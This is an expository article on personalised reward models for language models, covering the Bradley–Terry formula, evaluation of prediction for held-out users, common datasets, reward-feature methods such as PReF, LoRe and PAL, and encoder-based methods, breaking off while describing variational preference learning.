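# How well personalised reward models predict the preferences of people they were not trained on

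## Predicting which of two answers a stranger will prefer

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answer to a prompt. The score is meant to reflect how much people like the answer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores to shape what the chatbot writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to give answers that score well. In best-of-n, the language model generates n answers to a prompt and the developer's software keeps the highest-scoring one.

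Most reward models give an answer the same score for everybody, but people disagree about answers. A reply that suits a reader in a hurry may annoy someone who wanted the background. A personalised reward model produces a score that depends on who is judging. It learns from the choices of many people, then uses a few choices from a new person to predict the rest of that person's choices. Predicting the preferences of new people matters most in practice because, as Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Adapts to Any*, no developer can gather feedback from every potential user in advance.

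### From choices to scores

The raw material is the pairwise comparison, one person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. A comparison gives an order and no amounts. To get from orders to scores, most of this work relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the scores of answers A and B. The Bradley–Terry model puts the chance that a person picks A at

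$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prompts, one whose answers score 101 and 100 and another whose answers score 1 and 0. The formula makes the same prediction for both. So if an answer to one prompt scores 100 and an answer to another scores 1, the scores don't show which answer people like more, and a reward model of this kind can only rank answers to the same prompt.

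Training runs the formula in reverse. The developer has the choices and wants the scores. For each recorded comparison, the current version of the model implies some probability for the choice the person actually made. Maximum likelihood means looking for the model settings that make the product of all these probabilities as large as possible. In practice the software minimises a sum of penalties, one per comparison:

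$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Each training step adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty, which widens gaps that match people's choices and narrows or reverses gaps that don't.

A developer trains a pooled reward model on everyone's comparisons together, after removing the record of who made each one. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) likens this to assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of the population's.

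### Why pooling has a ceiling

The average user may not resemble anyone. Suppose people fall into two groups in how they choose between answers A and B. In the first group, which is 60% of the population, each person chooses A with probability 0.9. In the second, the other 40%, each person chooses A with probability 0.2. Across the population, people choose A 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the time, which matches neither group.

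A pooled model with unlimited data would learn this 62% preference for A, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5. The gap that fits the first group is 2.2, and for the second it is −1.4. The pooled model's best policy is to predict A every time, which will be right 62% of the time. A bigger network or more comparisons would not help, because the missing information is who is judging.

If the predictor knows which group a person belongs to, it predicts A for the first group and B for the second, and is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86% of the time. It is wrong the other 14% of the time because people's own choices are inconsistent, so no predictor can exceed 86%.

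Barreto and colleagues state the general result as a game in which a player bets on whether a person will pick answer A or B. Let $p_h$ be the probability that person $h$ picks A, and let E denote the average over people. A player who bets before learning who is judging can expect to win a fraction $\max(E[p_h],\, 1 - E[p_h])$ of the rounds. A player who bets after learning who is judging can expect to win $E[\max(p_h,\, 1 - p_h)]$, which is never smaller.

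The two quantities are equal whenever everyone leans the same way. If members of the second group in the example instead choose A with probability 0.6, the groups still differ, but both players bet on A every time and each wins 78% of the rounds. Knowing the person improves accuracy only on pairs where people lean in opposite directions, and a dataset may contain few such pairs. If one pair in ten divides people as sharply as the original example and everyone leans the same way on the other nine, full knowledge of the person adds 2.4 percentage points to overall accuracy.

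Real systems also lack full knowledge, so a personalised model must infer what a newcomer is like from a few choices. Suppose a second pair of answers divides the same people in the same proportions. If the newcomer picks B on it, the chance that they belong to the second group rises from 40% to 84%. A predictor that observes one such choice and guesses that the person will lean the same way again is right 76% of the time, more than halfway from 62% to 86%. Real comparisons are less informative, since a choice between two poems may reveal little about a choice between two tax explanations. The experiments in this field try to measure how much a few choices reveal about the others.

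### The test protocol

The experiments mostly follow the same steps:

1. Divide the people before any training. Some become seen users, whose comparisons train the model. The others are held-out users (many papers call them unseen), and the shared part of the model learns nothing from their comparisons.
2. Train the shared part on the seen users' comparisons, with a label showing who made each one.
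3. Take a few comparisons from a held-out user, the adaptation comparisons, and fit the model to that person. Usually this means freezing the shared part and adjusting a small set of personal numbers, though some methods instead feed the comparisons to the model as input.
4. Predict the same person's other comparisons and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the person chose.

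Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and guessing gives 50%. The number of comparisons a model gets from each new person varies widely. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts to some users with about four comparisons and to others with 50. Barreto and colleagues use 30 by default, and *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 300. To predict the choices of someone who has given no comparisons, a model would need other information, such as a description of the person.

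A new person is one kind of novelty and a new prompt is another. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, separate the two by splitting their data four ways:

| | Prompts from training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seen users | Training set | Validation set |
| Held-out users | Calibration set | Test set |

The validation set tests whether the model can predict the preferences of people it was trained on when the prompts are new. The calibration set contains new people's comparisons of answers that other people have already judged, and the model uses these to adapt to each new person. The test set is the hardest because both the person and the prompt are new. Using new prompts matters because the shared part of the model may have memorised which answers to the training prompts were popular, which could partly explain high accuracy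 for a new person on those prompts. On new prompts, the model has to generalise what it has learned about preferences.

Published results do not always measure the kind of generalisation a reader would assume. Barreto and colleagues distinguish intra-user generalisation (seen users, new comparisons) from inter-user generalisation (new users). They note that the published evaluation of variational preference learning, an influential personalised method from 2024, measured only intra-user generalisation, because the same four raters appeared in training and test. Test pairs can also leak into training when several people judge the same pair and the experimenter splits each person's comparisons separately, since a pair can land in one person's training half and another's test half.

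Experimenters can compute accuracy for each person and average over people, or pool all test comparisons and compute one figure. In a pooled figure, one person with 500 test comparisons counts as much as fifty people with ten each. Xu and colleagues mix the two conventions in one of their results tables, because the evaluation code for two of the rival methods pools comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues report a different measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which also runs from 50% for guessing to 100% but cannot be converted directly into accuracy.

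### What a personalised model has to beat

An accuracy figure means little without the scores of simpler baselines on the same comparisons. The lowest baseline is chance, at 50%. The next is an off-the-shelf reward model, which somebody else trained on other people's comparisons. Bose and colleagues use a public model from the Skywork family as this baseline.

A personalised model can beat an off-the-shelf one even if personalisation contributes nothing, because it also gains from training on the right kind of prompts and answers. To control for that, experimenters compare it with a pooled model, which is trained on the same comparisons but without information about who made each one. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) favours this baseline by training it on everything outside the test comparisons, including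 the held-out users' adaptation comparisons.

The fourth baseline is less common and more informative. The last layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of numbers that the network has produced for the answer (1,024 of them in the model that Barreto and colleagues use). This baseline trains a pooled model as usual, freezes everything except those final weights, and refits them separately for each newcomer. The shared part of the model is therefore trained without information about who made each judgement. If a more elaborate method cannot beat this baseline, then keeping track of who judged what during training has not helped. Dong and colleagues test a looser version of the idea, in which they continue training the pooled model for one pass over the newcomer's comparisons.

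The last approach trains a separate model for each user. It ranks first only when each person has supplied a great many comparisons. Dong and colleagues treat a per-user model trained on a person's complete data as the upper bound for any method that must adapt from a few hundred comparisons. With only ten comparisons per person, the per-user model ranks last, because a large network can fit ten choices perfectly and still predict the eleventh badly. It then serves as a baseline for checking whether using other people's data helps at all.

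Comparisons with rival personalised methods need more care than comparisons with these baselines. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, most methods use the same 4,096 numbers per answer, produced by one strong reward model, while two rivals use the much smaller and older language models that came with their published code. A gap between those two rivals and the other methods therefore reflects the underlying models as well as the methods. Bose and colleagues ran the same two rivals on a common set of numbers, which makes for a fairer comparison.

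### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from six datasets of comparisons. Researchers filter and split them in different ways, so the counts below describe one common version of each.

| Dataset | What the raters compare | Users | Comparisons per user | Who supplies the labels | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Chatbot answers in live conversations | 723 | Median 22 | People | Ryan and colleagues |
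| Reddit TL;DR | Two summaries of a Reddit post | 40 | About 4,000 | People | Bose and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, grouped by user | Answers from two anonymous chatbots | 131 | Median 7 | People | Ryan and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | Answers by eight language models to one prompt | 1,000 seen, 1,000 held-out | 45 for training, 9 for adaptation | Weighted mixes of ten reward models | Bose and colleagues |
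| P-SOUPS | Two answers to an instruction | 6 | About 9,000 | GPT-4, following a written preference | Dong and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, relabelled | Two answers to a prompt | 20–100 for training, 500 held-out | About 3,200 for training, usually 10–90 for adaptation | A formula over 13 features of the text | Barreto and colleagues |

PRISM is the broadest of the human collections. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 answers. The participants came from 75 countries through the recruitment platform Prolific, and the British and American groups included samples of 300 matched to the census (*PRISM-X*, 2026). In each conversation, the participant continued with the model whose first answer they had scored highest, and rated two answers from it at every later turn.

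Participants gave scores, so researchers build the pairs themselves. Ryan and colleagues form every possible pair within a turn and drop those whose scores differ by less than 10%. Bose and colleagues keep more people, 643 seen and 643 held-out, with fewer than four training or adaptation comparisons for each. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so different people did not judge the same pair. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues requires different people to judge the same pairs, so they had language models play the participants and add 50 judgements per prompt. Their results on "PRISM" therefore rest largely on simulated raters.

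Reddit TL;DR has thousands of comparisons from each of a few dozen workers, all on a single narrow task. Bose and colleagues keep the 40 workers with at least 50 annotations and put 20 on each side of the split. Dong and colleagues keep only the five most prolific workers.

The Chatbot Arena votes come from members of the public who typed their own questions and chose between two unnamed chatbots. Ryan and colleagues' filters leave 131 of 13,383 users. They first require at least five comparisons per user, then use a language model to pick out questions on which tastes might plausibly differ. Finally, they keep only the pairs on which five AI judges disagreed strongly, so the remaining set is difficult by design. Xu and colleagues prepare the votes differently, with 25 labelled pairs for each seen user and 12 for each held-out user, so the two groups' "Chatbot Arena" accuracies are not comparable.

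In the other three collections, no human chose between the answers. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) built *PersonalLLM* from 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight answers each, and had ten existing reward models score every answer. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten scores. Users differ most when a single setting puts nearly all of each user's weight on one reward model, and they become more alike as it spreads the weight across all ten. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users represent human behaviour faithfully. Bose and colleagues pair each user's highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which makes the comparison easier than one between answers with similar scores. Other experiments under the name *PersonalLLM* treat each reward model as one user.

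*Personalized Soups* (2023) introduced P-SOUPS. Its six users are instructions in three opposed pairs, listed in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). The first pair asks for answers that a primary-school pupil could follow or answers that only a doctoral student in the field could. The second asks for brief or complete answers, and the third for a friendly or unfriendly manner. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers, according to *BAPO* (2024).

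Barreto and colleagues replace the original labels in UltraFeedback, a large public set of prompts and answers, with the choices of simulated raters. They define 13 measurable properties of a text, including its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater likes or dislikes each property, which allows 8,192 different raters, and always picks the answer with the higher total score across the properties. The experimenters can therefore control exactly how many raters there are and how much they disagree. An older relabelling, UF-P-4, has only four raters, each of whom judges answers by one quality that GPT-4 had graded, such as honesty or helpfulness. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses it.

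These collections differ widely in how much a personalised model could improve on a pooled one. Dong and colleagues found that at least 30% of users disagree with the majority on 98% of pairs in P-SOUPS, 27% in TL;DR and 16% in PersonalLLM. They also found that the majority's choice in P-SOUPS matches each individual's only 51% to 59% of the time, so a pooled model can do little better than guess. In TL;DR it matches each of the five workers' choices 81% to 87% of the time, and some of the remaining disagreement presumably comes from people being inconsistent, which personalisation cannot predict. PersonalLLM, whose users are eight reward models, has the widest range, from 93% down to 33%. A pooled model would be wrong about the user at 33% about twice as often as it was right.

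## The view that people weigh the same features differently

On data like P-SOUPS, where a pooled model does little better than chance, a reward model needs some way to describe each person. The most compact description is a short list of numbers. Two readers who disagree about whether an answer is too long will usually agree about which of two answers is longer. If most disagreement is like this, people notice roughly the same qualities in a text and differ in how much each quality matters. A developer can then learn the qualities once, from everybody's comparisons, and describe a new person with one number per quality, for how much it counts for or against an answer.

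This view suits the task because a newcomer supplies so little information. Ten pairwise choices carry at most ten bits, which is too little to determine the billions of parameters in a language model but enough to narrow down a handful of weights. Learning which qualities people care about is harder, but the model can do that from the seen users' data, which is far more plentiful.

Nobody has to name the qualities either. Barreto and colleagues point out that people can easily pick the answer they prefer but often cannot say why they prefer it. The developer also avoids sorting people by demographics or personality type, a practice that Bose and colleagues criticise for hiding the differences within each group. The model can also represent a new user whose combination of tastes did not appear in training. For example, if some raters like detail and others like warmth, the model can learn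 both qualities and then represent someone who wants detail and dislikes warmth.

The idea has long been used in recommender systems. Bose and colleagues trace their method to collaborative ranking, which predicts how a person would rank many items from a few of that person's comparisons and those of other people. It represents scores as a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, and assumes that every row is a weighted mix of the same few rows. Shenfeld and colleagues cite psychological research that describes musical tastes with five factors. Neither precedent shows that preferences among chatbot answers are as simple.

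### The reward-feature model

Barreto and colleagues turn the view into a formula. A network computes d reward features for each answer y to a prompt x, and person h has d user weights. The reward is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results:

$$r_h(x, y) = w_{h1}\,\phi_1(x, y) + w_{h2}\,\phi_2(x, y) + \dots + w_{hd}\,\phi_d(x, y)$$

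A positive weight means the person likes more of the feature, and a negative weight means they like less. The network that computes the features can be as complicated as the developer wants, but the last step is a simple sum.

To build it, Barreto and colleagues took Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open language model from Google, and replaced its final layer with d outputs, one per feature. Each comparison in the training data has a rater ID, which can be an arbitrary number that doesn't identify the person. For each comparison, the software looks up that rater's weights, computes the two rewards and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between them. It then adjusts the network and the weights together to make the recorded choices more probable. Since all raters share the same few features, a feature that helps explain many people's choices improves the overall fit more than one that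 explains a single person's.

For a newcomer, the developer freezes the network and fits only the d weights. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, which here are the differences between the two answers' features. The penalty is a convex function of the weights, so it has no local minimum worse than the best fit. Software that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty therefore moves towards the best fit wherever it starts.

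Barreto and colleagues prefer a weighted sum to something more flexible mainly because it works with existing methods for steering a language model. These methods accept any weighted mix of rewards at the time of use, so a new user's weights can be used without retraining. A weighted sum is also easy to fit, they expect it to make each feature's contribution easier to inspect, and developers can add hand-made features for qualities such as safety or factual accuracy.

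### Fitting a newcomer by hand

Suppose the model has learned two features, which we will call detail and cheerfulness, although learned features don't come with names. A newcomer judges three pairs of answers. For each pair, the table shows the chosen answer's feature scores minus the rejected answer's.

| Comparison | Detail | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |

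The person chose the more detailed answer in the first comparison and the less cheerful one in the second. The third choice goes against both tendencies.

Start with both weights at zero, so that the model gives every choice a probability of 50%. Each comparison pulls the weights in the direction of its row in the table. The strength of the pull is the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer, so choices that surprise the model pull harder. At the start, the total pull is

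$$0.5 \times (2, 0) + 0.5 \times (0, -2) + 0.5 \times (-1, 1) = (0.5, -0.5)$$

The software therefore raises the weight on detail, lowers the weight on cheerfulness and recalculates. It stops when the pulls cancel, which happens at 0.347 for detail and −0.347 for cheerfulness. The model now gives the first two choices a probability of 67% each and the third 33%, and the total pull is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (2, 0) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (0, -2) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1, 1) = (0, 0)$$

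The model can use these weights to predict the person's choices on pairs they have never seen. If answer A scores 2 higher than answer B on detail and 1 lower on cheerfulness, the reward gap is 2 × 0.347 + 1 × 0.347 = 1.04, and the model predicts a 74% chance that the person prefers A.

The third comparison keeps the weights finite. Without it, larger weights would always fit the other two choices better, and the software's predictions would approach certainty on the basis of only two choices. A common way to prevent this is to add a penalty for large weights. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights, the first two comparisons alone give weights of 0.52 and −0.52.

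### Two near-identical models

PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, and LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, were published at about the same time and have almost the same architecture. They differ in how they are trained and in which weights they allow.

PReF addresses the instability of training. Fitting a newcomer is easy because the features are fixed, but training has to learn both the features and the weights, which the formula multiplies together. Changing a feature doesn't affect the predictions for a rater whose weight on it is zero, and changing a weight has no effect if the feature is the same for every answer. During training, the penalty has many local low points instead of one, so the result depends on where training started.

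Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compute a good starting point. They arrange the training data in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers, entering 1 if the rater chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. Singular value decomposition finds the few patterns whose weighted sums best reproduce the table. Each pattern supplies a starting weight for every rater and a starting feature difference for every pair. Because a new answer has no column in the table, they train the network to produce the feature differences from the text. They then refine the features and weights together by maximum likelihood.

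Shenfeld and colleagues also penalise large user weights, during training as well as adaptation. Different features and weights can fit the same choices in many ways. For example, doubling every weight and halving every feature leaves all predictions unchanged, so without a penalty either the weights or the features can grow very large. For each version of the method, they trained ten models with different random seeds. Results varied more from run to run without the penalty. They also varied much more without the computed starting point, especially for new users.

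Because of this starting point, PReF needs different people to judge the same pairs. But the table can have many gaps. In the expanded PRISM data, about 3% of the cells had entries.

LoRe is lighter because, in Bose and colleagues' experiments, the only shared part they train is a matrix. It turns the 4,096 numbers that a frozen reward model produces for each answer into B features. With ten features and the 643 seen users from PRISM, LoRe has about 47,000 trainable numbers, against roughly 2.4 million for the two rival methods they tested. Bose and colleagues also average the training penalty within each person before summing across people, so that a rater with thousands of comparisons doesn't dominate the features.

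LoRe's other change is to require a person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Barreto and colleagues remark that this slightly restricts what the model can express. Under this rule, the best weights for the three comparisons made by the newcomer in the example are about 0.90 for detail and 0.10 for cheerfulness, so a person who seemed to dislike cheerfulness now appears to like it slightly.

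LoRe can avoid this by learning a third feature that falls as cheerfulness rises, and training will tend to produce one if enough seen users dislike cheerfulness. Three features mixed in this way can cover any limited range of tastes about two qualities, just as a large enough triangle can enclose any patch of a plane. The rule therefore does little harm to predictions for newcomers within that range. A newcomer with more extreme tastes gets the best-fitting mix available. The rule also stops the weights from growing without limit when a newcomer has made only two or three choices.

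### Choosing the next question

If a newcomer will judge only a dozen pairs of answers, the choice of pairs matters. Comparing two answers adds little information if they differ in a quality whose weight for this person is already well estimated. PReF uses active learning, choosing each pair based on the person's earlier judgements.

After each answer, the software refits the weights and works out which other weights would still be plausible given the choices so far. It then looks for the pair whose predicted reward gap varies most across those plausible weights. Let Δ be the list of feature differences for a pair. The uncertainty about that pair is proportional to

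$$\sqrt{\Delta^\top H^{-1} \Delta}, \qquad H = \beta I + \sum_{s} p_s (1 - p_s)\, \Delta_s \Delta_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over the pairs already judged, $p_s$ is the model's probability for the outcome of pair s, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The matrix H records how much evidence the software has about each direction of taste. A pair adds most evidence when the model had no idea which answer the person would choose, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5.

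Suppose a different newcomer has judged two pairs, each differing by 2 in detail and not at all in cheerfulness, and chose the more detailed answer once and the less detailed one once. Both weights are still zero. The choices suggest that this person doesn't care much about detail, but they provide no evidence about cheerfulness. With β = 1, H has the value 3 for detail and 1 for cheerfulness. A pair that differs by 1 in detail therefore has an uncertainty of 0.58, and one that differs by 1 in cheerfulness has an uncertainty of 1, so the software will ask about cheerfulness next.

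Shenfeld and colleagues also describe how PReF can create new pairs instead of relying on existing ones, by steering a language model to write two answers at opposite ends of the most uncertain combination of features. On simulated raters, 15 chosen questions gave results as good as more than 40 random ones. This reduction depends on the features being right, since no question of this kind can uncover a preference that none of the features captures.

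### Ideal points

Many preferences peak at a middle value, as with a reader who wants an answer of about 300 words. A weighted sum seems to rule this out by implying that if some length is good, more is better. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model for such preferences in 1950. It represents each person by an ideal point in a space of possible items, and the person prefers whichever of two items is closer to that point.

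*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reward models. PAL learns a shared map that places answers in a space where distance matches people's sense of similarity. It also learns a few prototype ideal points, and each user's ideal point is a weighted average of these prototypes. To fit a newcomer, the developer keeps the map and the prototypes fixed and estimates only the newcomer's weights. For someone who has made no comparisons, Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the average of the users in the training data.

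This looks like a different theory of preference, but it is a close relative. Measure length in hundreds of words and let a be a person's ideal. Their reward for an answer of length x is the negative squared distance,

$$-(x - a)^2 = -x^2 + 2ax - a^2$$

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when they are compared. The other terms are a weighted sum of two features, −x² with a weight of 1 for everybody and x with a personal weight of 2a. A person whose ideal is 3 scores an answer of length 2 at −4 + 12 = 8 and one of length 5 at −25 + 30 = 5, so they prefer the shorter answer by 3. The negative squared distances, −1 and −4, also differ by 3. A reward-feature model can therefore represent peaked preferences if it learns the squared feature during training.

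Chen and colleagues do the same expansion in many dimensions when the shared map is linear. The reward gap splits into a part common to everyone and a part that is linear in the user's weights. Their second version of PAL replaces distance with how well an answer matches a direction in the space, where the direction depends on the prompt and the person. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

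In PAL, a mix of prototypes always lies in the region between them, called the convex hull. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model will not generalise to newcomers whose ideal point falls outside this region. LoRe's budget-like weights impose the same kind of limit. The reward-feature model and PReF don't have this limit because their weights can take any value.

### Making more of a few comparisons

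With three comparisons and 32 features, most of the weights depend on the method's starting assumptions. Penalising large weights is equivalent to assuming that the newcomer is indifferent to a feature until their choices suggest otherwise. Cai and colleagues instead use meta-learning to learn a starting point from other people.

During training, Cai and colleagues split each training user's comparisons into two parts. They start from a common set of weights and take a few fitting steps on the first part, as they would for a new user. They test the fitted weights on the second part and use the errors to adjust both the starting weights and the shared features. Over many users, the starting weights reach values from which a few steps improve the fit a lot. If most people like detail, the weights fitted to a new user whose comparisons never varied in detail will keep a typical preference for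 it. Typical weights may suit unusual people badly, so Cai and colleagues make the users with the largest errors count for more in training.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) object to two features of PReF and LoRe. Both methods fit each new person's weights without considering how tastes tend to be distributed among other people. Both also estimate a single set of weights, whether the person's choices have been consistent or not.

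Their alternative estimates a region for the newcomer in a space of preferences. A network reads each of the newcomer's comparisons and outputs a position and a variance, which measures how uncertain the position is. The method then averages the positions, giving the more uncertain ones less influence. On a single axis, a position of 1 with variance 1 and a position of 4 with variance 2 combine to a position of 2 with variance 0.67. The space also contains a learned landmark for each shared feature, and the closer the newcomer is to a landmark, the larger their weight on that feature. The method needs no fitting steps for a new person because the network produces the answer in one pass.

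Lee and colleagues also make predictions more cautious when the features disagree about a pair of answers. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two features, and answer A scores 3 higher on the first while answer B scores 1 higher on the second. The average gap is 1 in A's favour, which would ordinarily mean a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Their formula reduces this to 65% because the two gaps are far apart. The adjustment never changes which answer the model picks, so it can improve accuracy only through its effect on training. It also treats a person known to value both features equally the same way as a person about whom little is known.

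### More raters or more comparisons

All these methods assume that features learned from one set of people will suit others. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how badly that assumption can fail. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population that the model will serve, each judge n pairs. Let $L_S$ be a model's average loss on those comparisons, and $L_D$ its average loss over the whole population. The loss is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the actual choice, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

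$$|L_D - L_S| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, averaged over people. $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Only $V_{\text{within}}$ is divided by n, the number of comparisons per rater. As n grows, the within-rater part vanishes but the between-rater part doesn't change, so the bound settles at a constant above zero. Asking sixty people a thousand questions each therefore reveals much more about those sixty than about other people. The bound falls to zero only as the number of raters, m, grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

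The effect is large with plausible numbers, such as a budget of 60,000 comparisons, a 95% guarantee (δ = 0.05), a within-rater variance of 0.04 and a between-rater variance of 0.01. The variances are illustrative.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 600 | 100 | 0.014 |
| 6,000 | 10 | 0.0044 |
| 60,000 | 1 | 0.0025 |

If the 60 raters in the first row each made an unlimited number of comparisons, the bound would fall only from 0.0612 to 0.0611.

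Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for PAL with a linear map. Up to constants and logarithms, the extra loss on new users is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}$$

where K is the number of prototypes and D is how many numbers describe each answer. The first term is the error in the shared part, and it shrinks only with the number of seen users. The second is the error in locating the newcomer, which depends on how many comparisons that person supplies.

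Barreto and colleagues' formula applies to a single classifier, or rule for predicting choices, that the developer picked before looking at the data. Real training searches through a vast number of rules for the one that fits the data best, and some will fit by luck. A second result from the same paper accounts for this search by making g grow with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different rules. For a large neural network, that number is too big for the formula to give a useful figure, so the result is more useful for understanding what affects error than for predicting its size. The result also shows that if everyone agrees, a model that can treat people differently needs more data than a pooled model to do the same job, because it has more rules to search through.

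The last row of the table should not be treated as a recommendation either. The formula gives the best result for a fixed budget when each rater makes one comparison, but Barreto and colleagues note that this may not be feasible. A reward-feature model also could not learn from such data how tastes go together, because it needs several choices from the same person. A sensible design would recruit many raters and ask each for enough comparisons to estimate their weights.

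### What the simplicity costs

Barreto and colleagues concede that their model makes adapting to a new user as simple as possible but makes training harder, because the training loss has many local minima. They consider this trade-off worthwhile as long as developers have ample data and computing power for training but little of either for each new user.

The developer must also choose the number of features. A model with too few cannot represent some tastes, while Barreto and colleagues warn that one with too many may turn into a collection of separate models, one for each rater, whose features are of little use for predicting anyone else's preferences. Each added feature is also another weight to estimate from a newcomer's comparisons. Bose and colleagues try values between 2 and 50 and keep the one that predicts best on data set aside for the purpose. Shenfeld and colleagues found that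 gains flattened beyond six features on their expanded PRISM data, with 40 comparisons per newcomer. The strength of the patterns in their table of choices levelled off at about the same number, so they suggest inspecting the table first to reduce trial and error. Their raters were simulated, and real people may need more features.

The remaining assumption is that rewards are linear in the features. On its own, this rules out very little, because a model with as many features as raters can fit any group of raters exactly by using each person's reward function as a feature. The assumption is substantive only when a few features are enough to predict the preferences of people the model was not trained on.

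This view requires each person's weights to stay the same from one prompt to the next. But one person may want detail about taxes and brevity in recipes, while another wants the reverse. A single weight on detail cannot describe either person, so the model needs separate features for detail in tax answers and detail in recipes. If the importance of ten qualities varied independently across ten kinds of prompt, the model would need a hundred features, and a newcomer's judgements of thirty pairs of responses would not be enough to determine most of the weights.

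## The view that a person is better inferred from examples or a written profile

Four judged pairs of answers are too little data to determine most of a new person's weights, so those weights depend on the method's starting assumptions. The evidence that the choices do provide can also mislead. Cai and colleagues argue that fitting a person's parameters from scratch on so little data inevitably overfits, matching accidents of those four choices.

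Data on earlier users' preferences makes it possible to infer more from a newcomer's choices. Suppose that among 100 earlier users, 40 liked both brevity and bullet points, 40 liked neither, 10 liked only brevity and 10 liked only bullet points. People who like brevity pick the shorter of two answers 80% of the time, and everyone else picks it 20% of the time. If a newcomer sees two answers without bullet points and picks the shorter one, the chance that they like brevity rises from 50% to 80%. The chance that they like bullet points also rises, from 50% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, because 80% of the earlier users who liked brevity also liked bullet points, compared with 20% of the rest.

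A reward-feature model can capture some of this by learning a feature that mixes the two qualities. But in methods such as LoRe, the developer picks a standard procedure for fitting a new person's weights, and training never tests that procedure on people with four comparisons. The alternative is to train a model to predict a person's preferences from a few choices, or to use a language model that has already learned a lot about people's tastes from ordinary text.

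### Embeddings tied to a user ID

The most direct way to make a reward model personal is to give it the identity of the person judging. Dong and colleagues tested a version that puts the user's ID in front of the prompt. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* goes further and learns an embedding, a list of numbers, for each ID. The model receives the embedding along with the text, and training mixes two penalties for every comparison:

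$$-\alpha \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid u) - (1-\alpha) \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid u_0)$$

Here u is the person who made the choice, u₀ is a generic user who stands for everybody, and α sets the balance between them.

However, an ID is only a label, and the model has no embedding for a stranger's ID. It can use the generic user's embedding instead, but then it makes the same predictions for every stranger, as a pooled model would. Dong and colleagues therefore list the method as unable to adapt to new users. A developer could fit a new embedding to the stranger's comparisons, but that again means estimating many numbers from four choices.

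### Encoders that compute a description

An encoder is a network that computes the embedding from the person's comparisons, so it works for anyone who has made a few. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use one in variational preference learning (VPL). They assume that a person's choices depend on a hidden description z, a list of numbers that the encoder has to infer:

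1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding.
2. A small network combines the embeddings of the two answers in each comparison, in an order that shows which one the person chose.
3. An attention layer, which lets the comparisons influence how much each of them counts, merges them into a mean and a variance for every number in z.
4. A reward network takes z and the embedding of a new answer, and outputs this person's reward for it.

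Training adjusts the encoder and the reward network together to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{chosen}}, z) - r(y_{\text{rejected}}, z)\big)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

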